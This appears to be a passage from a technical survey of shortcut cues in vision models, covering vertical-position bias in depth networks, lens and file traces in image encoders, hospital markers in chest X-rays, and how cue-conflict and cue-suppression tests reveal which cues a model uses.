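Distance is continuous, so a baseline that predicts it from vertical position alone is a curve. The curve gives the average true distance at each image row in the training images, and these averages serve as the predictions for new images. If the baseline's error is close to the network's, the network may be using little besides vertical position. For pairs of objects, a simpler version is to count how often the lower one is nearer.

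Neither measure detects cues that work only in combination. Each of the two numbers in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR task has a V of zero with the label, and camera tilt may be almost as weakly associated with distance.

### Colour fringes from the lens

People don't notice some of the most predictive cues. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, found an early example by accident. To teach a network about objects from unlabelled photographs, they gave it two patches from one photograph and trained it to predict which of eight positions the second patch had relative to the first. The task is much easier for a system that recognises a cat's ear and a cat's nose. They tried to block easier solutions by leaving a gap of about half a patch between the two patches, so that textures and edges would not continue from one to the other,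 and by shifting each patch at random by up to 7 pixels.

The network learned to solve the task using chromatic aberration, which occurs because a lens focuses different wavelengths slightly differently. In some cameras, this shrinks the green part of the image toward the centre relative to red and blue. Edges then have thin green and magenta fringes, and the offset between the colours depends on where the edge lies relative to the centre of the lens. A network that detects the offset can locate both patches and work out their relative position without recognising anything in them. Doersch and colleagues noticed this because some patches that the network treated as similar came from the same part of the image, regardless of what they showed.

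They then trained a network to predict a patch's absolute coordinates. On the tenth of images where it did best, its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Choosing the best tenth makes the network look more accurate than it was overall, but the error rose to 0.321 when they removed the green-magenta component of every pixel, a change people hardly notice. For a pixel with red, green and blue values (r, g, b), this means calculating c = (2g - r - b)/6, then adding c to red and blue and subtracting 2c from green. A greenish pixel of (100, 160, 100) has c = 20 and becomes a neutral (120, 120, 120).

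Like the shadow under a car, colour fringes have a physical cause, but the network used them as a heuristic. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) points out that aberration varies between lenses, and Doersch and colleagues' network had no information about the lens. The fringes also let the network solve the task without learning what the task was meant to teach.

An automatic search can find cues such as colour fringes at high-contrast edges. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) trains a second network to alter the images slightly so that the task becomes harder. On the patch-position task, the most visible changes were to these fringes.

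### Camera and file traces in modern encoders

Many vision systems rely on an encoder, a large network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers usually leave the encoder unchanged and build a small classifier or search tool on top, so any irrelevant information in the embedding passes to everything built on it. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 encoders for metadata traces, the faint pixel patterns left by a camera, its settings or the file's processing.

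The researchers trained a linear classifier to identify each property from the embeddings alone, a technique called probing. Vision-language encoders such as CLIP, which learn by matching images with captions, were the most sensitive to metadata. With the best of these, the classifier identified JPEG setting, sharpening and resizing with more than 80 percent accuracy, compared with 17 to 33 percent for guessing.

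For camera properties, Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr. The subject of a photograph can reveal the camera, since people photograph birds with long lenses, so the researchers covered the central 95 percent of each image. They also made sure that no photographer had pictures in both the training and test sets. The classifier identified which of nine manufacturers made the camera from the remaining border. Its accuracy was above 20 percent for every vision-language encoder and above 30 percent for some, compared with 11 percent for guessing.

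These traces also affected results. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used each photograph to search for its partner. Every encoder did worse when the other photographs in the collection came from the same type of camera as the query. One fell from almost perfect to below 85 percent because it sometimes ranked a different scene from the same type of camera above the same scene from the other type.

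Encoders that learn without labels or captions were generally less sensitive. They are trained with heavy augmentation, which randomly changes the colour, sharpness and framing of images so that the encoder learns to ignore these differences. Ramos and colleagues found that adding colour changes and blur to a CLIP-style encoder's training reduced the traces. However, SigLIP, another vision-language encoder, retained less information about JPEG settings even though it was trained without heavy augmentation, so they did not settle on a cause.

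### Why the traces are there

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that encoders keep these traces because the traces predict the labels. It tests this with separate metrics for encoding and distraction.

Encoding is how accurately a linear classifier can identify the metadata from the embedding. Distraction is how much the metadata interferes with recognising the subject. To measure distraction from JPEG settings, a test image is classified by the labels of the images with the most similar embeddings, under two conditions. In one, images of the correct class have the same JPEG setting as the test image and all others have a different setting. In the other, this is reversed. The distraction score is the difference in accuracy between the two conditions, which would be zero if JPEG settings had no effect. For cameras, the score is the difference between the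 two search conditions in the smartphone test.

Stojnić and colleagues first used Cramér's V to measure the association between JPEG settings and class in two versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. For four network designs, the versions trained on ImageNet-21k encoded more metadata than those trained on ImageNet-1k, and the metadata interfered more with their predictions.

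Both values of V are small, and part of each is probably chance. With many classes, and fewer JPEG settings than classes, random variation alone gives a V of about √((r - 1)/n) for r classes and n images. That is 0.028 for ImageNet-1k and about 0.039 for the full ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images in nearly 22,000 classes. If the published figures are uncorrected, subtracting the square of the chance value from the square of each figure and taking the square root leaves about 0.038 and 0.054. ImageNet-21k still has the stronger association, but it also differs in size and labels, so comparing the datasets cannot isolate the effect of JPEG settings.

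The controlled experiment does this better. Stojnić and colleagues randomly assigned each ImageNet-1k class one of 22 fairly high-quality JPEG settings. They recompressed each image with its class's setting with probability p and with a random setting otherwise, so V is roughly p. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the dataset.

At p = 0, a linear classifier could barely identify the JPEG setting from the network's embeddings. As p rose, both encoding and distraction increased. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed when the correlation was weak but fell when it was strong. When Stojnić and colleagues recompressed the test images by the same rule as the training images, accuracy rose. The network was therefore using the compression pattern to identify the class. Two vision transformers gave similar results.

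As p rose, the embeddings also revealed more about resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, which the experiment had not tied to the classes. Stojnić and colleagues also tied resizing to the classes instead of JPEG settings, and this too made networks more sensitive to metadata. They conclude that the network learns to keep fine pixel detail in general. A strong association between one file property and the labels is therefore a reason to test the model for other properties, even those with little association.

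In a variant of the experiment, they tied JPEG settings to every image in some classes and to none in the rest. This seemed to affect the networks more than tying the same percentage of images in every class, perhaps because it gives a higher V. Tying 20 percent of the images in every class gives a V of 0.2, while tying all the images in 20 percent of the classes gives about √0.2, or 0.45. By the same arithmetic, a V of 0.047 could come from tying about 5 percent of the images in every class or all the images in about two classes out of 1,000. A low overall V can therefore hide a few classes that the cue identifies perfectly, so the classes are worth checking individually.

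Captions can have the same effect as class labels. LAION is a very large collection of captioned images from the web, and about 40 million images in the version that Stojnić and colleagues used still carry the camera's record of its settings. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found, for instance, that football photographs tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. They then made three subsets of 6.4 million images, with V values of 0.396, 0.255 and 0.166 between topic and camera settings, and trained encoders on each. (The camera labels here combine four properties, so these values are not comparable with those for ImageNet.)

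The strongest correlation consistently produced the most distraction and the worst recognition of subjects, while the weakest tended to produce the least distraction and gave the best recognition. The encoding results were less clear, so an audit that measured only encoding could have missed the effect.

### Reducing sensitivity to the traces

Stojnić and colleagues tested two remedies under the correlations that occur naturally in ImageNet, one of which was to add colour changes, conversion to grey and blur to the training images. Blur alone reduced sensitivity to file processing but had little effect on sensitivity to camera traces. Combining all three changes reduced both sensitivities.

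The other remedy works on a finished encoder. It adds one linear layer and trains it against a linear classifier that tries to identify the JPEG setting. The classifier learns to read the setting from the layer's output, then the layer learns to make the classifier's predictions uninformative while staying close to the original embedding. The two alternate ten times. For a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet-1k, the results were:

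| Remedy | JPEG setting identified | JPEG distraction | Resizing distraction | Camera distraction | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| Augmentation | 30.7% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Adversarial layer | 31.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

The adversarial layer was trained only on JPEG settings, but it also reduced distraction from resizing and camera type. With both remedies, distraction from JPEG settings almost disappeared, although a classifier could still identify the setting more than 16.7 percent of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points.

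Augmentation also raised the network's accuracy on sketches from 26.4 to 30.0 percent, and on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes from 34.5 to 37.7 percent. Stojnić and colleagues attribute such gains to less reliance on metadata, but training on grey and recoloured images would probably help with sketches even if metadata played no part. The adversarial layer is better evidence for their explanation, because it uses no colour changes and tended to help the most sensitive encoders most, though it sometimes hurt less sensitive ones.

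Removing the traces is not always desirable. In the recompression experiment, the networks most sensitive to metadata were also better at detecting AI-generated images, and fine pixel patterns are legitimate evidence for that task.

### Hospital and scanner marks in medical images

Medical images often contain both visible marks, such as text in a corner, and invisible traces of the equipment. Zech and colleagues studied chest X-rays from three hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2 percent of the X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). As a cue-only baseline, they ranked each X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the image, and got an AUC of 0.861.

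A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two, which is less impressive next to the baseline. It scored only 0.805 and 0.733 when tested on each hospital separately, where the hospital's identity is no help. It scored 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9 percent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Cropping out the metal tokens at the edges of the scans would not have prevented this. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent confidence.

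To test whether networks exploit this, they varied how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5 percent, a network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the original hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana. Ranking images by hospital alone would score 0.50 with equal rates and about 0.76 with the unequal rates.

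Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers built datasets in which an X-ray's source perfectly predicted its diagnosis. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced a common design that took positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and negative ones from the NIH. Source and diagnosis then have a V of 1, so any mark of the source predicts the label. Networks trained on this data lost half of their predictive performance on images from elsewhere. Swapping the left/right markers between positive and negative images changed the networks' predictions more than swapping random patches did.

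DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on a dataset whose images all came from one region of Spain, but these networks generalised poorly too. They warn that testing on images from another hospital may not reveal every shortcut, because some shortcuts also work there. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex at any hospital, and sex may correlate with the diagnosis at all of them.

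Current models still carry traces of the scanner. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, examined 18 public encoders on chest X-rays from 79 sites. A linear classifier identified the scanner's manufacturer from the embeddings with 85.7 percent accuracy, compared with 31.9 percent for always guessing the most common manufacturer. For the institution, accuracy was 46.6 percent, compared with 20.3 percent for always guessing the most common one.

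### Why association does not establish use

A strong association in the training data shows that a model could use a cue, but the model may still rely on a more available one. As with position information, finding the cue inside the model does not show that the model uses it either. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that the site of a brain scan can be recovered from a network's output even before the network has learned anything from brain scans. An image's pixels contain traces of the scanner, and some of these survive almost any processing. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) therefore measures how much a model encodes about the scanner separately from how well the model works on a new scanner.

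A component that responds strongly to a suspicious mark may still have no effect on the answer. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examined an attention head, a part of a transformer that weights some image patches more than others. In 62 percent of 200 chest X-rays, the head gave the corner where hospitals print text more than twice the weight of the central area. Painting over the text shifted the head's attention toward the lungs. But disabling the head in a diagnostic model changed the diagnosis for only 4.9 percent of the X-rays where it had favored the corner, compared with 5.2 percent of the rest. Disabling two more heads as well raised these figures to 9.8 and 11.7 percent.

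Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information about the text. The results are equally consistent with a model that detects the text but doesn't use it in diagnosis. Painting over the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would test this more directly.

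## Setting cues against each other

An investigator can test whether a model uses a cue by changing the cue and seeing whether the model's answer changes. Ordinary photographs make this hard because cues such as size and position change together. A cue-conflict test uses images in which two cues point to different answers, so the model's answer shows which cue it uses. Geirhos and colleagues ran a simple version of this test when they moved their stars and moons to other corners of the picture.

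### The three sets of images

The investigator chooses two cues and makes three sets of images. In the first set only one cue varies, and in the second only the other. In the third set, the control, both vary together, as they would in a real scene. If a model fails on the control, something else about the images caused the failure, and the model's answers on the other two sets are hard to interpret.

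In the earlier example, the image of a car 20 m away is 54 px high, and its tyres meet the road 59.4 px below the horizon. Moving the car to 40 m would halve both numbers. Someone editing the image can also halve only one of them, and the size and position formulas then disagree:

| Image | Height of car | Contact point below horizon | Distance from size | Distance from position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
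| Original | 54 px | 59.4 px | 20 m | 20 m |
| Both changed (control) | 27 px | 29.7 px | 40 m | 40 m |
| Position only | 54 px | 29.7 px | 20 m | 40 m |
| Size only | 27 px | 59.4 px | 40 m | 20 m |

A model that uses only position will answer 40 m for the position-only image and 20 m for the size-only image. A model that uses only size will answer 20 m and 40 m. Many models could fall in between. For example, one that weights position at 0.7 and size at 0.3 would answer 34 m and 26 m.

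### Cars pasted into road images

Van Dijk and de Croon ran this test on four depth networks from 2017 and 2018. MonoDepth learned from pairs of images from two side-by-side cameras, SfMLearner and LKVOLearner from video, and Semodepth from both image pairs and measured distances.

They cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI images and pasted them into others. To keep the results plausible, they labelled each object with its place relative to the camera (one lane to the left and facing the camera, for example) and each background with the places that were free. They did not know the true distance to a pasted car, so they used relative distance, where 1.0 corresponds to the car's original size and position. They then raised the relative distance to 3.0 in steps of 0.1. At 3.0 in the control images, the car is a third of its original height, and its ground contact point is a third of its original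 distance below the horizon.

Each network's distance estimate came from a flat region on the front or rear of the car. Averaging over the whole car would have included the network's estimate of the car's length, which might depend on apparent size even if the distance estimate did not.

When both cues varied, three of the networks estimated the relative distance well, while LKVOLearner overestimated it. When only position varied, all four still estimated the distance roughly, with Semodepth's estimates slightly too low and the others' slightly too high. When only size varied, no network's distance estimate changed, even for a car that had shrunk to a third of its height.

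Van Dijk and de Croon concluded that the networks rely mainly on vertical position, largely regardless of their design or training method. They did not determine why. The training images may have varied too little, or the cause may be that convolutional networks respond to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears, but not when its size changes.

In *Excavating the Potential Capacity of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2021) favour an explanation based on the training data. They conjecture that almost every training image shows the relationship between vertical position and distance, while far fewer contain useful examples of the other cues. To weaken this relationship, they trained a network on images after replacing a horizontal strip in each with one from another image, sometimes also swapping the upper and lower parts.

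### Image row or distance from the horizon

Moving a pasted car up the image also moves it closer to the horizon, so this test cannot show whether a network measures the car's height in the image or its distance from the horizon. The difference matters because only the distance from the horizon stays correct when the camera tilts.

Van Dijk and de Croon therefore checked whether MonoDepth's depth maps follow the horizon. MonoDepth outputs disparity, which is inversely proportional to distance. Under the position formula, disparity on a flat road is proportional to y - yh, the number of rows below the horizon, so it falls linearly to zero at the horizon. They fitted a line to the road surface in each disparity map and extended it to zero to find the horizon level the map implied. They compared this with the true level, measured by the car's laser scanner, in 1,892 unmodified images.

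When the true horizon moved by 10 pixels, the horizon in the depth map moved by 6 on average, a slope of 0.60, with a correlation of 0.50. The slope would be 0 if the network's estimates relied on a fixed camera, and 1 if they followed the horizon perfectly. The researchers had expected one or the other.

The true horizon varied by only about 10 pixels in either direction, and random errors in the laser-based estimate of its level would pull the slope towards zero. A second experiment avoided both problems by cropping each image at seven different heights, up to 30 pixels above or below the centre, which imitates a camera tilt of two to three degrees. The depth map of the central crop served as the reference. All four networks responded to the shift in the horizon but underestimated it.

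The estimated distances to obstacles also changed, and for a distant car the change can be many metres. Cropping moves an obstacle and the horizon by the same number of rows, so the gap between them stays the same. A network that measured this gap would have given the same distance for every crop. The networks therefore seem to rely largely on the obstacle's row in the image.

Tilting the crops sideways by up to 10 degrees, to imitate camera roll, gave a similar result. The road surface in all four networks' depth maps tilted in the right direction, but by too little.

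### What MonoDepth treats as an obstacle

The position formula works for any object standing on the road. But when van Dijk and de Croon pasted a refrigerator and a dog into road images, MonoDepth's depth maps showed an empty road. The network was relying on some feature of cars that these objects lack.

They tested colour and texture first, by measuring MonoDepth's accuracy on altered versions of the KITTI images:

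| Images | Mean relative error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 12.4% | 6.1 m |
| Greyscale | 13.0% | 6.4 m |
| False colours, with original brightness | 12.8% | 6.4 m |
| Each object in one unrealistic flat colour | 19.2% | 8.5 m |
| Each object in the average colour of its class | 24.4% | 9.4 m |

Removing or changing the colours made little difference as long as brightness stayed the same. Replacing each object with a flat patch did much more harm. Realistic flat colours were worse than unrealistic ones, which suggests that the network relies on contrast between neighbouring regions and very little on correct colour.

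They then removed parts of a car. MonoDepth still detected the whole car when its interior was missing, so it seems to find the outline and fill in the rest. When only the bottom edge was missing, it detected the sides as two thin objects. Shapes that resembled no real object also appeared in the depth map, at distances that seemed to depend on the position of their lower edge.

This pointed to the bottom edge, which for a car usually includes the shadow underneath. Van Dijk and de Croon pasted a shape into 60 backgrounds and varied the thickness and brightness of its bottom edge. A black edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the average distance error below 10 percent, measured against the estimate for a realistic shape. A white edge did not, although it contrasted with the road about as strongly. An earlier version of the study, which covered only MonoDepth, had concluded that an object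 needs a strong edge where it meets the ground, but the result for white edges indicates that the edge must also be dark.

Finally, they added a black shadow beneath the refrigerator and the dog, and both objects appeared in the depth map. The refrigerator appeared only up to the gap between its doors, presumably because the network treated that horizontal line as the top of the object.

### Later depth networks

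These results do not hold for every depth network. DPT, which is built on a vision transformer, still uses the contact point in the same tests, but it also uses apparent size. It follows changes in camera tilt better than MonoDepth does and detects the refrigerator even when it has no shadow. However, DPT learned from a much larger and more varied set of images, so the improvement may have little to do with the transformer.

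*Exploring Geometric Consistency for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Lian, Ye and colleagues, 2021) tested two networks that find cars and estimate their 3D positions, by pasting cars into KITTI images. Both cues changed the estimated distance, and apparent size had the stronger effect. These networks were also trained on KITTI, so its level roads and fixed camera alone do not determine which cue a network will use. The task may explain the difference. A car detector has to estimate each car's physical dimensions, which the size formula requires, while a depth network assigns a distance to every pixel, most of which are not on a car.

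Newer depth networks can use size when it is the only cue. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2026) tested the smallest version of Depth Anything V2 on rendered scenes that each contained a single depth cue. The network put objects in the right depth order 99 percent of the time when the cue was height in the image, and 91 percent when it was relative size. Because the two cues never appeared together, the test does not show which one the network would follow if they conflicted.

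### Consistent and counter examples

Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can also be tested without making new images. *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung et al., 2026) took existing benchmark questions about which object is nearer or farther and sorted them by the objects' positions in the image. A question is a consistent example if the farther object is higher in the image, so that the rule "higher means farther" gives the right answer, and a counter example if the farther object is lower. Questions are ambiguous if the objects' vertical positions differ by less than 5 percent of the image height.

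In EmbSpatial-Bench, a benchmark of indoor scenes, 80.9 percent of the examples are consistent and 10.7 percent are counter examples. For CV-Bench-3D, the figures are 60.5 and 10.8 percent. Excluding ambiguous questions, the rule gives the right order for 88 percent of EmbSpatial-Bench and 85 percent of CV-Bench-3D. A model could therefore fail on every counter example and still get a good overall score.

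Every model that Min and colleagues tested did better on the consistent examples than on the counter examples. On EmbSpatial-Bench, the largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B, answered 73.3 percent of the consistent examples and 41.7 percent of the counter examples correctly. RoboRefer, a small robotics model trained on more than 20 million samples, scored 87.0 and 59.7 percent. The gaps were much smaller on CV-Bench-3D, at 7.3 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-235B and 3.5 for RoboRefer.

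That benchmark has only 65 counter examples, so an accuracy near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 12 points, and a gap of 3 or 4 points could easily be due to chance. The 129 counter examples in EmbSpatial-Bench are enough to establish the larger gaps, but they do not show that vertical position causes those gaps. An object that is lower in the picture but farther away may also be partly hidden or unusually small, and either could make the question harder.

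### A tunnel that frees height from depth

To separate vertical position from these other differences, Min and colleagues rendered a scene called SpatialTunnel. The camera looks straight along a square tunnel 2 m wide. Two objects sit at fixed depths, each on the floor, a wall or the ceiling. Moving an object around the tunnel changes its height in the image without changing its distance.

Each of the two objects takes 16 positions, which gives 256 arrangements. Each arrangement has 12 versions that vary in shape, colour, size and lighting, for a total of 3,072 images. For every image, the model answers four questions about whether each object is closer or farther than the other. The right answer is "yes" to two of them and "no" to the other two, so a model that always answers "yes" does no better than chance. The score is the probability the model gives to the right answer, and chance is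 0.5.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.776 on consistent arrangements and 0.360 on counter arrangements. The second score is below chance, which means the model tended to choose the wrong answer when it matched the height cue. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 0.948 and 0.880, and RoboRefer 0.816 and 0.770.

Min and colleagues also measured how often two commercial models, both since superseded, answered yes-or-no questions correctly. In its default mode, GPT-5.2 was right for 67.3 percent of consistent arrangements and 55.2 percent of counter arrangements. With reasoning turned on, it was right for 98.0 and 92.2 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on counter arrangements (93.3 percent) than on consistent ones (90.5 percent). Vision-language models therefore don't always rely on height, and how much GPT-5.2 relied on it depended on whether reasoning was turned on.

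### More spatial training data

A natural remedy is to train a model on more questions about space. Min and colleagues fine-tuned three models on mixtures of five spatial datasets, with 80,000 to 2 million samples. The table compares each original model with the version trained on 2 million:

| Model | Gap on EmbSpatial-Bench (points) | Gap on CV-Bench-3D (points) | Counter score in SpatialTunnel |
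|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 28.6 → 25.8 | 17.7 → 18.3 | 0.487 → 0.630 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 21.9 → 19.6 | 34.4 → 3.4 | 0.471 → 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.1 → 36.9 | 20.1 → 8.2 | 0.360 → 0.353 |

Min and colleagues describe the bias as intensifying with more data. That fits Qwen2.5-VL on EmbSpatial-Bench, where accuracy rose on consistent examples and fell on counter examples. It fits NVILA only in the early stages, because the gap between the two accuracies on EmbSpatial-Bench widened to 42.2 points after 80,000 samples, then narrowed with more data. This resembles what Marty and colleagues found with coloured digits, where small datasets favoured the simple cue and larger ones the reliable cue.

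The gap between a model's accuracy on consistent and counter examples can shrink without the model improving. Qwen2.5-VL's gap on CV-Bench-3D shrank mainly because its accuracy on consistent examples dropped from 75.5 to 62.0 percent, while its accuracy on counter examples hardly changed. A model that guesses at random has no gap, so interpreting the gap also requires the accuracy on counter examples.

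Training can also make a model rely more on a second cue, apparent size. In another version of the tunnel, Min and colleagues kept both depths fixed and enlarged the farther object while shrinking the nearer one. After training on 2 million samples, Molmo's average score rose from 0.589 to 0.801, but the gap between its scores where size helps most and where it misleads most grew from 0.057 to 0.246. NVILA changed in a similar way. The extra data made both models better at judging depth and more dependent on apparent size. RoboRefer's average score was about the same as the trained Molmo's, and its gap was only 0.061. But the two models differ in more than the amount of training data, because RoboRefer was also trained on images with measured depth.

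### Eight cues, one at a time

A vision-language model may answer wrongly because it misjudges the image or because of how the question is worded. Liu and colleagues built a test that varies both. Each scene contains five objects of the same kind. One, the target, is either larger and farther away than the others or smaller and nearer, and the camera is placed so that the difference in size cancels the difference in distance. All five then appear equally far away, and the image contains no usable depth cue.

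They add cues to this starting point one at a time. Raising the camera introduces height in the image, and moving it sideways makes one object cover another. Moving the target towards or away from the camera introduces relative size. The other single cues are familiar size, shadow, texture, haze and focus blur. Linear perspective is a ninth cue, but it needs a visible ground surface, so they could test it only in combination with height.

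Twelve vision-language models answered questions about whether the target was nearer or farther than the rest. Their overall accuracy ranged from 47 to 56 percent, where random guessing would give 50 percent. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 54 percent for height and for relative size, and 49 to 50 percent for the other six cues.

Liu and colleagues conclude that no model performed significantly above chance, but GPT-4.1 mini was right 72 percent of the time when height was the only cue and 63 percent when relative size was. The test had 13,746 single-cue images, so guessing is very unlikely to explain these scores. The other models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and ten small open models, so the averages are weak evidence about larger or newer ones. The images are also hard. Even Depth Anything V2, which did so well with height and size, scored only 47 to 59 percent with each of the other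 cues.

To measure the effect of wording, Liu and colleagues wrote 1,026 versions of the question. Some asked whether the target was closer or farther and others whether it was in front or behind, and some offered a choice while others asked for yes or no. Liu and colleagues sorted the questions into 42 groups by wording. They calculated each model's accuracy in each group on images with a near target, then took the standard deviation across the groups. If a model were right 90 percent of the time in half the groups and 30 percent of the time in the other half, the standard deviation would be 30 points. They did the same for 36 groups of images with different cues.

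For all 12 models, the wording of the question made more difference than the cues. The standard deviation across wordings averaged 31 points. When the target was farther away, LLaVA-1.5 was right 32 percent of the time when choosing between two descriptions, but 85 percent when asked whether the target was behind the others. The correct answer to that question was "yes", which LLaVA-1.5 tended to give anyway. VILA-1.5 mostly picked whichever option came first.

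Difficulty in identifying the target explains little of this. Average accuracy on the rendered images was 48 percent with the vaguest description of the target, and marking the target with a red circle raised it only to 51 percent. A model that doesn't use the cues will also vary little between them, so the comparison between the effects of cues and wording partly reflects the low accuracy. The comparison does show that a single phrasing can make such a model look much better or worse at seeing depth than it is. The four balanced questions in SpatialTunnel control for the tendency to say "yes", but not for every effect of word choice.

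### Objections to the method

Pasted images are unnatural, and a network may respond to mismatched lighting or visible seams. The control images address this concern for three of van Dijk and de Croon's networks, which judged distance well when both cues varied. LKVOLearner failed the control, so its other results are weaker evidence. The control is necessary because pasting can reduce accuracy even when the geometry is right. When Lian and colleagues pasted in cars with the correct size and position, a standard detection score fell from 54.3 to 35.2 for one of their networks and from 49.9 to 36.2 for the other. The horizon test avoids this problem because it used unmodified photographs.

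Rendered scenes avoid seams but can exaggerate a conflict. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (Zou and Marttinen, 2026) tested 11 models on rendered scenes and on photographs with measured depth. For Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on rendered scenes fell from 94.4 percent when the cues agreed with the true depth to 42.8 percent when vertical position contradicted it. In photographs it fell from 89.2 to 75.0 percent, because natural conflicts are less extreme. The bias appears in both kinds of image, but rendered scenes give a poor estimate of how many errors it causes in ordinary use.

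Pasted images also have no true answer. A car that shrinks while its tyres stay in place could be a smaller car at the same distance, and one that moves up the image without shrinking could be a larger car farther away. On flat ground, a network that ignores apparent size would be right in both cases. So the pasted cars show which cue the networks use, but only the tilted crops show that using it this way leads to errors. People do not ignore size in this situation. Van Dijk and de Croon cite an experiment in which the apparent size of cubes influenced people's distance judgments, even though they did not know the cubes' true size and could see their height in the visual field. In rendered scenes such as SpatialTunnel, the true order is known, so an answer that follows the misleading cue is wrong.

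Another objection is that conflicting cues force a system to make a choice that ordinary images do not. A system might average two cues when they roughly agree and discard one when they differ greatly. A test with only large conflicts would then suggest that the system never uses the discarded cue. Researchers can check for this by starting with small conflicts and increasing them gradually. Van Dijk and de Croon first changed the relative distance by only 10 percent, and the estimates in the size-only images stayed flat throughout, so the networks probably did not ignore size just because the conflict was too large. In Zou and Marttinen's study, by contrast, the vision-language models' answers shifted gradually as the misleading cue grew stronger, which suggests that the models weigh several sources of information. The correct depth order can be read from the internal activations of some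 models that answer wrongly.

A model that follows one cue in a conflict may still use others. MonoDepth's distance estimates varied more when size stayed fixed than when both cues changed, so size may have contributed, or the mismatch may have disturbed the network in some other way. The cue a model didn't follow might also be enough by itself if the other were missing.

A test that sets two cues against each other can miss a third. A pasted car brings its outline, its texture and the shadow beneath it, and all of these move with it. The position-only images therefore could not have shown that MonoDepth relied on a dark edge at the bottom of the car. Van Dijk and de Croon discovered this only when they began removing parts of the car.

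## Removing one cue at a time

Cue suppression means weakening or removing one cue, leaving the others as intact as possible, and measuring how much accuracy the model loses. If a classifier's accuracy falls by 5 percentage points without colour and by 20 without texture, the classifier seems to rely more on texture. Van Dijk and de Croon used greyscale road images for a test of this kind. Suppression doesn't need a second cue that points to a different answer, so it also works on medical scans and satellite images, for which convincing cue conflicts are hard to create. But the operations for removing different cues are not equally strong, and each one also damages other information in the image.

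Raw accuracies are also hard to compare across tasks, because guessing does better on some than on others. One can rescale them so that 1 is the accuracy on the original images and 0 is chance:

relative accuracy = (A_suppressed - A_chance)/(A_original - A_chance)

If accuracy on a two-class task falls from 90 to 70 percent, the relative accuracy is (70 - 50)/(90 - 50) = 0.5. The same fall on a task with 1,000 classes gives about 0.78.

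### What each operation damages

| Operation | Target | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Patch shuffling (cutting the image into a grid and reordering the squares) | Arrangement of parts | Adds straight edges, mixes object with background, changes vertical position |
| Smoothing | Fine texture | Softens outlines and erases small objects |
| Greyscale | Colour | Erases boundaries between regions of equal brightness |
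| Background removal | Surrounding scene | Leaves a cut-out edge or an unnatural filling, and removes useful context |
| Frequency filtering | Either broad gradients or fine detail | Changes overall brightness and colour, or blurs edges |

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured some of these effects on 800 photographs. They gave each altered image a texture score, based on local contrast and fine detail, and a shape score, based on how well its edges matched the original's. A score of 1 means no change. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly spares strong edges, lowered texture to 0.52 and shape to 0.80. Gaussian blur, which smooths everything, lowered them to 0.35 and 0.66. Shuffling the squares of a six-by-six grid lowered shape to 0.18 but left texture at 1.00. However, the texture score cannot exceed 1,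 so it would not reflect any fine detail added by the new edges between squares.

To measure how much the artificial edges from shuffling reduce accuracy, Burgert and colleagues drew the grid lines from a shuffled image onto the unshuffled original. With an eight-by-eight grid, a ResNet-50 with basic training had a relative accuracy of 0.54 with the lines alone and 0.07 with shuffling, so the lines accounted for about half of the loss. With a four-by-four grid, a ResNet-50 with more modern training scored 0.87 and 0.84, so the lines accounted for most of the loss. The lines also interrupt outlines, so this control probably overstates the effect of the artificial edges somewhat.

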